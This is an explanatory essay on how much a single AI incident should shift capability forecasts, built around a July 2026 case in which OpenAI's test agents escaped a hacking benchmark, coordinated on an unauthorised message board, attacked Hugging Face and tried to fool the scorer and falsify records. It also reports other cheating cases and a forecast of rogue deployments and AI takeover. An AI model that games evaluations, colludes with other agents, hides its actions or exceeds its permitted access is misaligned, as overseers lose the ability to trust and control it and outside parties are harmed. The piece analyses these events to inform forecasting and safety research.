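# How much one real-world AI incident should change a forecast of AI capabilities

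## Incidents, benchmarks, forecasts and the rule for updating

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system does something alarming in the real world, forecasters of AI progress have to decide how much to change their estimates. Officials face the same decision, often with less time. For example, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. (An agent is an AI system that performs tasks by taking actions on a computer, such as running code or browsing the web.) Someone who had expected nothing like this before 2030 might abandon their forecast, while someone who had watched successive models improve on hacking tests for two years might not change theirs at all.

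A capability forecast is a probability distribution over what AI systems will be able to do by given dates. For example, it might give a 30% chance that an AI system can run a small software company without human help by the end of 2027, and a 70% chance by the end of 2029. Forecasters can usually draw on benchmarks, which are a steadier source than the news. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks scored the same way for every model.

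In October 2026, a run of disclosures of critical software flaws became known as "Black October", the supposed moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. It prompted the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to re-examine his views publicly in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). To answer a question like his, a forecaster needs to know what kind of event happened, what the benchmarks already implied, and how much more probable the event was under one view than under the other.

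### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event outside a controlled test in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted against its operators' intent. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares official definitions and finds that they differ mainly over whether to include near harm. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes both harm and near harm. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts only events that led to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The European Union's AI Act similarly defines the "serious incidents" that companies must report. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, is narrower in most respects but includes one kind of event that need not hurt anyone. A model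 deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring can count if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and the developer was not running a test meant to provoke it.

Forecasters have good reason to include near misses in their evidence. An agent that gets into a hospital's network before a technician notices and cuts it off has shown much the same skill as one that nobody notices, even though the technician's intervention makes the damage far smaller.

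Incidents are harder to count than to define. Sidhu and colleagues list it as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm that spreads across many deployments of one model. This matters to a forecaster because ten break-ins by ten different routes are much stronger evidence of skill than one trick that worked ten times.

News reports often group three other things with incidents. One is a hazard. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD definition of a hazard as an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". For example, an AI office assistant that can access a user's whole machine when its task needs only one folder is a hazard. The assistant may never have done anything remarkable, so its excessive access is evidence of how people set it up but hardly any evidence of what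 it can do.

A laboratory demonstration shows that a system can do something under conditions that researchers chose. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an AI to attack. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes its hardest range so far, which has stronger security controls than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models took over the range in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, the training and filters that limit what a public version will do. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, gave GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*,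 2026). The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. It worked offline in a sealed environment, and the researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome.

A benchmark result differs from a demonstration mostly in breadth and repetition, since a benchmark applies one scoring rule to many tasks and many models. AISI's ranges become a benchmark once enough models have attempted them. A test can also become an incident. The Hugging Face attack started inside a test, but it counts as an incident because the agents reached a company that had no part in the test.

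### How benchmark scores become a forecast

Any single benchmark wears out. Models tend to reach the top of the scale within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, and a test that every leading model passes can no longer rank them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by joining many benchmarks into one scale. For each benchmark Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve linking a model's general ability to its expected score, which in its standard form is

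expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D the difficulty of the benchmark and s the steepness of the curve. Epoch fits all the curves together, using the results of models that took several tests, so that an easy old test and a hard new one end up on the same ruler. The units are arbitrary: Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. The record in November 2026 was 174, which Claude Fable 5.2, from the AI company Anthropic, reached on its release that month.

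The Cyber-ECI applies the same method to hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced it with about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model turns a software flaw into a working attack. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 171 in October 2026. However, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, warn that some models' scores are based on only a few tests.

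A third measure uses human time instead of an abstract scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR is an independent evaluator of AI systems, and its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes the difficulty of the tasks, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. There is no trustworthy current figure for the strongest models. METR posted a notice in May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. Of the 228 tasks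 in the suite that METR (2026) released in January, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those.

To turn scores into a forecast, one fits a line through the best score at each date and extends it. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Starting from the 137 scored by o1-mini, one of those first models, a line with that slope reaches about 167 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 scored seven points above that, which puts it half a year ahead of the line. The same line reaches about 181 in November 2027, but a forecaster would put a wide range around that number, because individual scores already have a 90% interval of roughly three points either way and the trend itself could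 change.

The slope of the trend has changed before. Models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended that rate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have expected about 144 by November 2026, thirty points too low.

Benchmarks are useful because they record failures as well as successes. If a model fails 60 of 100 tasks, all 60 failures count toward its score, and the next model attempts the same 100 tasks. The drawback is that the conditions are artificial. METR's tasks are self-contained, with instructions a newcomer could follow and a success criterion that a computer can check, and METR found that agents do worse as tasks get messier. Epoch's researchers saw a similar gap when they gave six leading models 11 tasks from their own jobs, with about as much context as a new hire would get. The models did best on well-defined coding and data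 analysis and fell short on work that needed broader judgment, such as designing an informative experiment. The newest models did not close the gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for an Epoch employee, including the two that lead the ECI.

An incident is a single unplanned observation under real conditions. Nobody simplified the task, the defenders were whoever was on duty, and the victim's network had the oddities that test designers leave out. Incidents can also reveal behaviour that no one had thought to test for, which is one reason Sidhu and colleagues want better reporting of them. But an incident has no score. It may be the first attempt or the ten-thousandth, and no other model has faced the same situation, so it can't be placed on a common scale with other results.

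### Bayes' rule in odds form

Probability theory has an exact rule for combining a forecast with a new piece of evidence. In its most convenient form it is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The prior is the probability that a forecaster gives the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. For a claim H and evidence E:

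P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The derivation starts from the ordinary form of Bayes' theorem, in which P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), and P(not H | E) equals P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E). Dividing the first equation by the second cancels P(E), the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose a forecaster is assessing the claim that AI models anyone can download can now break into a well-defended company network without human help. A security firm reports that an attacker has used such a model to do this. If the claim is true, suppose the forecaster would have given a 30% chance to such a report within the past three months. If the claim is false, the chance is still 10%, because firms misattribute attacks, and a skilled person may have done the hard parts without anyone noticing. The likelihood ratio is 30 / 10 = 3.

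A doubter who began at 20% had odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 3 to 4, or 43%. A believer who began at 80% had odds of 4 to 1, which become 12 to 1, or 92%. Both read the report correctly and applied the same ratio, but the doubter moved by 23 percentage points and the believer by 12, and they still disagree. The number of percentage points an incident should move a forecast therefore depends on where the forecast started. When two people argue about an incident, it helps to check whether they disagree about the ratio or only started from different forecasts.

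A famous victim or a taunting message from the agent makes an event easier to remember, but vividness by itself does not change the ratio of the two probabilities. The size of the update also doesn't depend on how surprising the event was. A report with a 3% chance on one view and a 1% chance on the other would be far more surprising than the one above, yet it would justify exactly the same update. A dramatic detail should affect the forecast only if it is more likely on one view than on the other. For example, complete logs showing that no person typed anything during the break-in would count, because they are hard to reconcile with the explanation that a hidden human expert was involved.

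People tend to forget the lower half of the ratio, which is the probability of the incident without any advance in AI, but Lambert considered it. While he was writing about Black October, news broke of a suspected theft at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. He observed that hacks have plagued that industry for so long that it is a poor place to look for new harm from AI. A big theft from an exchange was already quite probable without an advance in AI, so the ratio is close to 1 and the news should move a forecast very little, however many billions are missing.

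The size of a possible loss should affect the choice of precautions, but not the estimate of how likely the loss is. An official can leave the probability of a catastrophic attack at 5% after an incident and still order costly precautions, because a 5% chance of an enormous loss is a large expected loss.

### Three separate questions

A headline about a rogue agent tends to start arguments about what AI can do today, how fast it is improving, and how dangerous it is. Each argument is about a different claim H, so the same event has a different likelihood ratio for each.

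Incidents bear most directly on what AI systems can do now. If an agent really did break into a network unaided, at least one system can do it at least some of the time.

The same event may be almost no evidence about the speed of progress. If the existing trend already put models at that level by 2026, a break-in that year is about as likely under that trend as under one twice as steep. Measuring speed requires comparable observations from different dates, and even those are easy to over-interpret. Bogaart and colleagues called a record score that was clearly above the trend "just one data point". The answer also depends on whose progress one measures. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist split the ECI record by company. On that reading, OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only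 in late 2025. An apparent new acceleration of the whole field could therefore be one company speeding up as another had a year earlier. Epoch AI adds that the speed-up since 2024 may not extend to work whose correctness is hard to check.

Danger depends on ability and on much else, including whether a model tries to do harm, what safeguards surround it and how well its targets defend themselves. Ability and danger were easily confused in the argument over Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills so dangerous that it set up a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Some sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks and that its release had led to no catastrophe. Their reply mixed evidence about ability, the benchmark scores, with evidence about danger, the absence of a catastrophe. Epoch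 AI reviewed the public evidence and judged Mythos Preview well ahead of trend at building attacks. The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release gives little reason to doubt that conclusion. Similarly, AISI's takeovers of Zero Energy are strong evidence of what the two OpenAI models can do, but much weaker evidence about the public versions, which run with their safeguards on.

A system with no special ability can also cause harm. Ezell and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable. The case is useful evidence for someone deciding whether to give agents that sort of access, but it is almost no help in forecasting what the best models can do, since any program that can issue system commands can wreck a computer.

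## What an incident is evidence of: ability, inclination and circumstance

An AI agent can break into a company's network only if it is able to, is inclined to try, and is in circumstances where the attempt can succeed. Benchmarks mostly measure ability. Inclination, which researchers also call propensity, is how likely a model is to attempt an act it can perform. Circumstance covers everything outside the model, such as the task and access people gave it, whether anyone was watching, and how well the target defended itself.

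Safeguards can change a model's inclination or its circumstances. Training a model to refuse hacking requests makes it less likely to try, while a monitor that cuts off suspicious sessions removes the opportunity without changing the model.

The probability of an incident is the product of the three:

P(incident) = P(able) × P(attempts | able) × P(succeeds | able and attempts)

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a company's newest model is able to break into a typical firm. They give a 5% chance that a model with that ability would try it during a test, and a 25% chance that the test's isolation and the firm's defences would leave it an opening. Their forecast for a break-in during the test is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.25, or 1%.

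If the break-in then happens, the forecaster should hardly change their forecast of capabilities, even though they gave the event a 1-in-100 chance. Their estimate of ability rises only from 80% to near certainty, a factor of 1.25, while their estimates of inclination and circumstance rise by factors of 20 and 4. The three factors multiply to 100, so almost all of the surprise came from low estimates of what the model would try and how much room it would have. A forecaster who overlooks this may well conclude that AI is much further along than they thought.

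Ability can't be fully separated from circumstance, because the skill an attack takes depends on the defences it meets. A burglary through an unlocked door is poor evidence that the burglar can pick locks. Ability is therefore always relative to a particular target, and the weaker the target, the less an incident should raise estimates of ability.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running several of its models through ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark with 898 tasks. Each task gives an agent a piece of software with a known flaw and asks it to build an attack that uses the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards because it wanted to find out the most they could do. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a research model that the company never meant to release was mainly responsible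 for the incident.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

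The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities across OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, according to Alexander Barry in Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day. By then, agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

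The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they did not need the answer key that early accounts assumed they were after. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about that scorer so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the attack did not raise their scores.

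### Whether benchmarks had already shown the ability

In an analysis published the day after OpenAI's announcement, Barry argued that nobody should have been surprised that the models could carry out the attack on Hugging Face. He reasoned that tests had already shown leading models, with safeguards off, finding unknown flaws in real software and turning flaws into attacks on realistic systems, and that the attack on Hugging Face took the same skills.

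He cites five sets of tests for the first premise. The first two are ExploitGym itself and ExploitBench, where a model must build attacks that a malicious website could use to take over a visitor's browser. The third is AISI's cyber ranges, where GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had both consistently taken full control of a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimated would take human experts several working days. Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, but that range is harder. The last two, CyScenarioBench and FrontierCyber, come from Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models. On FrontierCyber, Sol discovered several previously unknown vulnerabilities in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices.

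This premise is well supported. The results came from several organisations, were public before OpenAI's announcement, and covered Sol, one of the models that took part. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the *Brief independent investigation*. But OpenAI describes the main model as comparable in scale to Sol, so a forecaster did not have to extrapolate far.

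Mythos and Sol had both scored far above the earlier trend on the Cyber-ECI, Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. Anyone following the index had good reason to revise their forecast when those scores came out, and little reason to revise it again in July. Someone who hadn't been following it did learn something about ability from the attack, but could have learned it earlier and in more detail from the tests.

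Other readers took the same benchmarks as a sign of weakness. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, a commentary for network defenders, cites success rates of roughly 10–20% for the strongest models on ExploitGym and a similar test. These rates can understate a model's ability to break into a company. ExploitGym prescribes the flaw that an agent has to use, and every failed task lowers the score, while a real attacker can give up on whatever isn't working and needs only one way in. By July, OpenAI's models had between them also produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 tasks.

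According to the technology newsletter Platformer, some safety experts saw the attack as a sign that OpenAI's models were capable enough to reach the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework. A company might reasonably want to see a real case before declaring that a model has reached such a threshold, because the declaration can have major consequences. But a forecaster has no reason to wait for one if test results already make the ability likely.

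### What the agents were inclined to do

Barry did not claim that anyone had foreseen the agents' behaviour. He said the model's choice to attack was a very important aspect of the incident, then set it aside. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, found nearly all the surprises in the agents' behaviour. She published a list of five things she had been wrong about when the investigation began, and Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* goes through them.

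The first surprise was that 700 agents attacked together, when Cotra had imagined a few escaping separately. The second was that the agents had several busy channels for communicating. She had read reports that they were "leaving notes" for one another, but suspected a garbled account of something ordinary. The third was about what the agents wanted, which she, like everyone else, had thought was the answer key. The fourth was that individual agents would risk failing their own task so that the others could learn something from it. The fifth was how hard the agents worked to falsify the records of what they had done.

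Nothing on this list is about agents being better at breaking into servers than Cotra had expected. The last item comes closest to a surprise about skill, because she had not previously seen agents cover up misbehaviour in a sophisticated way. But Greenblatt notes that the agents, which were trying to fool the scorer, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

Cotra then wrote that the attack felt to her "more than 50% of the way" to a complete takeover by AI, measured from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier. She also thought that leading agents would probably be capable, within another six months, of setting up a "rogue deployment", in which agents keep running covertly inside an AI company and outside its control. She expanded the passage on 30 August after questions from readers. The six months apply only to the rogue deployment. She finds it plausible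 that the agents would then draw newer models into the group and weaken the company's monitoring, while the company handed more and more of its work to them. They would seize power later still, when governments and militaries might depend on the same systems.

Only part of this forecast comes from the incident. Cotra already expected extremely rapid advances in capabilities, and writes that she "continue[s] to expect" them. The incident added to her forecast on what she calls "propensity dimensions", including the scale of cooperation, the ambition of the agents' goals and their deceptiveness. She reasons that one more jump of the same size could motivate agents to try very hard to keep a rogue deployment going. A reader who accepts all five of her surprises but expects slower progress in capabilities could reasonably reject the six-month figure.

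The records also give a rough rate of participation, which incidents rarely provide. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. Their written reasoning shows agents recognising that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joining anyway. Platformer reports that the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent actually did so.

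That 90% is not a reliable estimate for AI agents in general, because most of the agents in the attack ran on one research model, many had already been looking for ways to cheat, and they were all reading one another's encouragement. The attackers' share of all the agents OpenAI launched (700 out of tens of thousands, or less than 4%) is misleading too, because most of the others seem never to have found the message board and so never faced the choice.

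Scott Alexander thought that even the inclination was already known. In his Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident*, he called the attack a natural outgrowth of "two priced-in facts": AIs had been finding wild ways to cheat on benchmarks for years, and they had recently become at least as good at hacking as the best humans. He still regarded it as a real and important case of a misaligned AI going rogue, but one he had expected. In a later post, *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he found it hard "to inhabit the worldview of people who updated on this".

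Plenty of evidence supports the first of his two facts. Barry says that someone at AISI accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge, and the model tried to get into the test's own infrastructure and set off a security alert. This resembles the Hugging Face attack on a smaller scale. Alexander describes how Mythos found the answer key to a test it was taking while exploring a misconfigured machine. Anthropic happened to be using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the output showed the model working out how to hide what it had done. The Decoder, a news site about AI, reports that METR had documented dozens of such incidents across all the major AI companies.

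Cotra was surprised even though she works at METR. The most likely explanation is that she and Alexander were thinking of forecasts of different breadth. "Some AI agent will cheat on a test by hacking something it shouldn't" was close to certain by mid-2026. "Hundreds of agents will organise themselves for days, give up their own scores for the group and attack another company" was much less likely, and it is only one of many ways the broad prediction could have come true. They also had different information, because Alexander wrote both posts before the investigators reported, when the public story was still about a model trying to steal an answer key.

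Even Alexander allows for a small update. While disagreeing with the economist Tyler Cowen about the lack of serious harm, he wrote that it had been "(just barely) plausible" beforehand that AI would not go rogue and try to hack people. He considered the matter settled afterwards. For someone already 95% confident, that is an increase of at most five percentage points.

The economist Joshua Gans changed his view much more. In *It's worse*, Gans (2026) says he had been an optimist about AI. He had argued against slowing AI down because of hypothetical scenarios, and for acting once evidence of harm appeared. After reading the investigators' report, he decided that the evidence had arrived, "much faster than I imagined". His reasons are mostly about inclination. The agents had found a way of solving their problem that the test explicitly ruled out, and hundreds of them then joined a research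 effort, which Gans compares to the Manhattan Project, to see whether they could get away with it. The models' power shocked him less, since he had always thought that dangerous AI would have to be powerful. Even if he and Alexander agreed on every fact about the attack and on its likelihood ratio, Gans's view would still have changed more because he started with a lower estimate of the danger.

Sam Altman's reaction is harder to interpret. The news site Forkast reports that OpenAI's chief executive, speaking on a podcast, called the attack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally". In 2023 he had dismissed a public letter calling for a pause in AI development, but now he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Alexander was baffled, because Altman had read the literature on AI risk and ought to have been expecting something like this. But people can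 give an event a fair probability and still be shaken when it happens, and they can change their minds about policy without changing a forecast. A visceral feeling isn't a probability, so it is little help to anyone else in deciding how far to update. OpenAI's decision to pause training on the model is better evidence of how seriously the company took the attack, because a pause costs money.

### Disabled safeguards and weak defences

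Security practitioners were more interested in the circumstances. SANS Internet Storm Center stressed that OpenAI had deliberately turned the safeguards down, and so had measured the most the agents could do instead of how they normally behave. The agents used familiar techniques, combining exposed credentials with unknown flaws, but they had put the whole chain together without supervision, which was new. SANS also advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it. There is now much less reason for that suspicion, because Hugging Face had announced the intrusion before OpenAI came forward, and the outside investigators had access to more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. However, the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

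Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack*, collected similar views from researchers who thought the attack was loud, old-fashioned and stoppable. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that the agents' access to four accounts on other online services "wasn't so much a breach as the front door was left open". The remark applies less well to the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents used previously unknown flaws. But Hugging Face was still an inviting target. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) passes on Martin Alderson's observation that the company has an "enormous attack surface" because so many of its services run untrusted code and models.

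Weak defences reduce what the attack can show about the model's skill, but disabled safeguards increase it, because nobody can see how well a model hacks if it refuses to try. The missing safeguards are therefore no reason to think the research model less capable. Beth Barnes of METR made a related point in a comment that Alexander reprinted, saying that testing models that seldom refuse is extremely important for understanding how dangerous the leading models could be.

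That the attack was clumsy and conspicuous is also weaker evidence of limited ability than it looks. The agents may have been unable to attack quietly, or they may not have been trying to. Cotra leans toward the second explanation, and thinks the agents could easily have been stealthier if they had focused on human investigators instead of the scorer. Even though the attack was conspicuous, OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to connect it to its own agents.

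The test itself may have been the most important circumstance. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these were impossible because the prescribed flaw could not be exploited, which ExploitGym's designers had not intended. Agents that could make progress on their task mostly had no reason to use the message board. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks that agents discussed there came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one: (93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700).

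Impossible tasks gave the model an occasion to cheat, and it had already acquired a tendency to do so in training. David Spies, in a passage that Alexander quotes, blames the test's design. He argues that ExploitGym's designers knew that their puzzles had unintended solutions and, instead of removing them, added a judge to fail anyone who used one. But people often give agents impossible tasks without realising it, so agents getting stuck is not unusual. OpenAI traced part of the behaviour to training. When it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that agents had probed more and more often for hidden files and for the limits of their tools, and that training had then reinforced the habit.

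Whether other models share that tendency is a separate question. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research warned against citing the attack as proof that alignment training, meant to make models behave as their developers intend, does not work. He suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models involved no such training. Alexander thought this was a good reminder but, at that stage, also a guess. Platformer reports that AISI, in a study of hacking tests, found that every model it examined tried to cheat at least some of the time, so some inclination to cheat is widespread. There is no comparable evidence yet that models in general would go as far as these agents did.

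### How much of the disagreement is left

Sorting the reactions by whether they concern ability, inclination or circumstance removes most of the apparent conflict between them. Barry's claim that the models were known to be capable of the attack is compatible with everything that surprised Cotra, and the practitioners' complaints about OpenAI's precautions are compatible with both. Alexander and Gans differ mainly in what they expected beforehand.

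Experts still disagree about how much better containment can achieve. SANS Internet Storm Center draws traditional lessons: isolating whatever runs code, keeping credentials short-lived and watching for automated accounts that behave oddly. Cotra, in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, calls it a "losing battle" to concentrate on securing the test environments. She argues that agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motivations are the same, will try their hardest to find holes. The two sides are forecasting whether attackers' skill or defenders' precautions will improve faster, and we can't tell from one break-in in July. Barry's forecast also depends on the other two factors. He expects many more attacks of this sophistication if such models become widely available or if AIs again launch attacks by themselves.

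Of the three factors, outsiders know least about inclination. OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not cover the two questions that matter most for estimating the model's inclination: whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the attack was part of a broader pattern.

### Coordination as an ability

Cotra treats cooperation as part of inclination, but cooperating well is also an ability that a group of agents may lack. None of the results on Barry's list comes from hundreds of agents pooling their discoveries. If the attack depended on such pooling, it required an ability that the benchmarks had not measured, and Barry's second premise is false. He could not have allowed for this, because he wrote five weeks before the investigators published the scale of the collaboration.

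Platformer quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that the agents' cooperation is the whole reason the attack was a wake-up call. He calls such cooperation "an incredibly hard thing to do", thinks that humans have historically been very bad at it, and worries that AI systems are better at it and much faster. OpenAI likewise concluded that by pooling their work the agents had amplified their capabilities "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

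Sharing discoveries could greatly increase a group's chance of success. Suppose an intrusion requires three separate discoveries, and any one agent has a 5% chance of making each of them. An agent working alone makes all three with probability 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. If a hundred agents work in isolation, the chance that at least one of them makes all three is about 1.2%. If the hundred share what they find, each discovery needs just one finder, and the chance that at least one agent finds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. The group's chance of getting all three is then 98%, even though no agent has become better at hacking. The example favors cooperation because it assumes that the agents' chances are independent and that sharing has no drawbacks.

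Accounts differ on how much the attack on Hugging Face depended on agents working together. According to the investigators, one agent found working login credentials and, the next day, a first flaw. After another agent reproduced the result, hundreds more joined the attack, and a different agent was later the first to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's shorter summary credits the whole chain of exploits to one agent using the shared credentials. If that version is closer to the truth, the break-in itself depended less on teamwork.

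The projects from which the attack grew provide better evidence of teamwork. One agent acted as a coordinator and, while it was active, gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point taken on work that traced back to the coordinator. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. A lone agent could not have benefited from some of the experiments, because the agent that ran them had to sacrifice its own task and only the others could use the result.

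Yet those milestones were steps towards deceiving the scorer, and the agents never found a general way to do that during the period under investigation. The investigators say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Agents got in one another's way, and OpenAI quotes one complaining that others were blocking its work and had ignored its requests to pause. OpenAI also believes the unauthorised contact grew out of training that deliberately teaches models to work together. So the company had reason to expect some skill at cooperation, even if the public benchmarks did not show it.

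A forecaster can handle this by estimating the abilities of a single agent and a large group separately. The attack adds little to what the tests had already shown about a single agent's hacking. It should count for much more in the estimate for a large group, because there are far fewer observations of what several hundred agents can do together, but the forecaster should allow for doubt about how much the teamwork contributed.

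An experiment could reduce that doubt. Researchers would set the same targets for one agent with a very large budget, a hundred isolated agents and a hundred agents allowed to share, keeping total computing constant. If the sharing agents did much better than the isolated ones, coordination would be worth tracking in benchmarks as an ability. Researchers would need a separate test of inclination, to see whether agents start to share without being told to. Both tests would have to use a different model, because OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the one behind the attack, and even the investigators could not run it.

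## How many attempts lie behind one success

The break-in at Hugging Face proves that AI agents could get in, but a forecaster can't estimate how often they would succeed without some idea of how many times they tried.

If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

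P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know whether a model succeeds at an attack once in 100 tries or once in 10,000, and then learns that it has succeeded at least once. If the model made 10 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 9.6% at the higher rate and 0.1% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is about 96 to 1, so a forecaster who gave the higher rate a 5% probability should raise it to 83%. If the model made 20,000 attempts, at least one success was practically certain at the higher rate and 86% likely at the lower one. The ratio is then about 1.2 to 1, and the forecaster should only go from 5% to 6%.

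| Attempts | Chance of a success at 1 in 100 | Chance of a success at 1 in 10,000 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.1% | 96 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.0% | 64 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 10.5 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.6 |
| 20,000 | almost 100% | 86% | 1.2 |

News reports seldom give the number of attempts. A forecaster who thinks 10 and 20,000 attempts are equally likely should average the chances in those two rows, which gives 55% at the higher rate and 43% at the lower one. The ratio is about 1.3, much closer to the 1.2 for 20,000 attempts than to the 96 for 10, because the success is a sign that there were many attempts.

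All this applies when the forecaster hears only that a success occurred. A complete log is far more informative. If it shows exactly one success in 20,000 attempts, the higher rate is almost impossible, because at that rate there would have been about 200 successes.

Leaving out the number of attempts can lead to absurd estimates. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) discusses Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. The paper divides the loss by the firm's maximum exposure, which it puts at $500 million, and by 0.9 for the degree of automation, and infers that each update had about a 98% chance of failing. At that rate, the firm would have been unlikely to survive its first few updates. The estimate is so high because the formula describes the average loss over many updates,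 but the paper applies it to the one that went wrong.

### What to count as an attempt

Evaluators who run a test ten times can report all ten results. AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts at The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over and would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports three complete takeovers and an average of 22 steps completed. A later version of the model succeeded six times out of ten, according to The Decoder. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes between them, the later one would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time.

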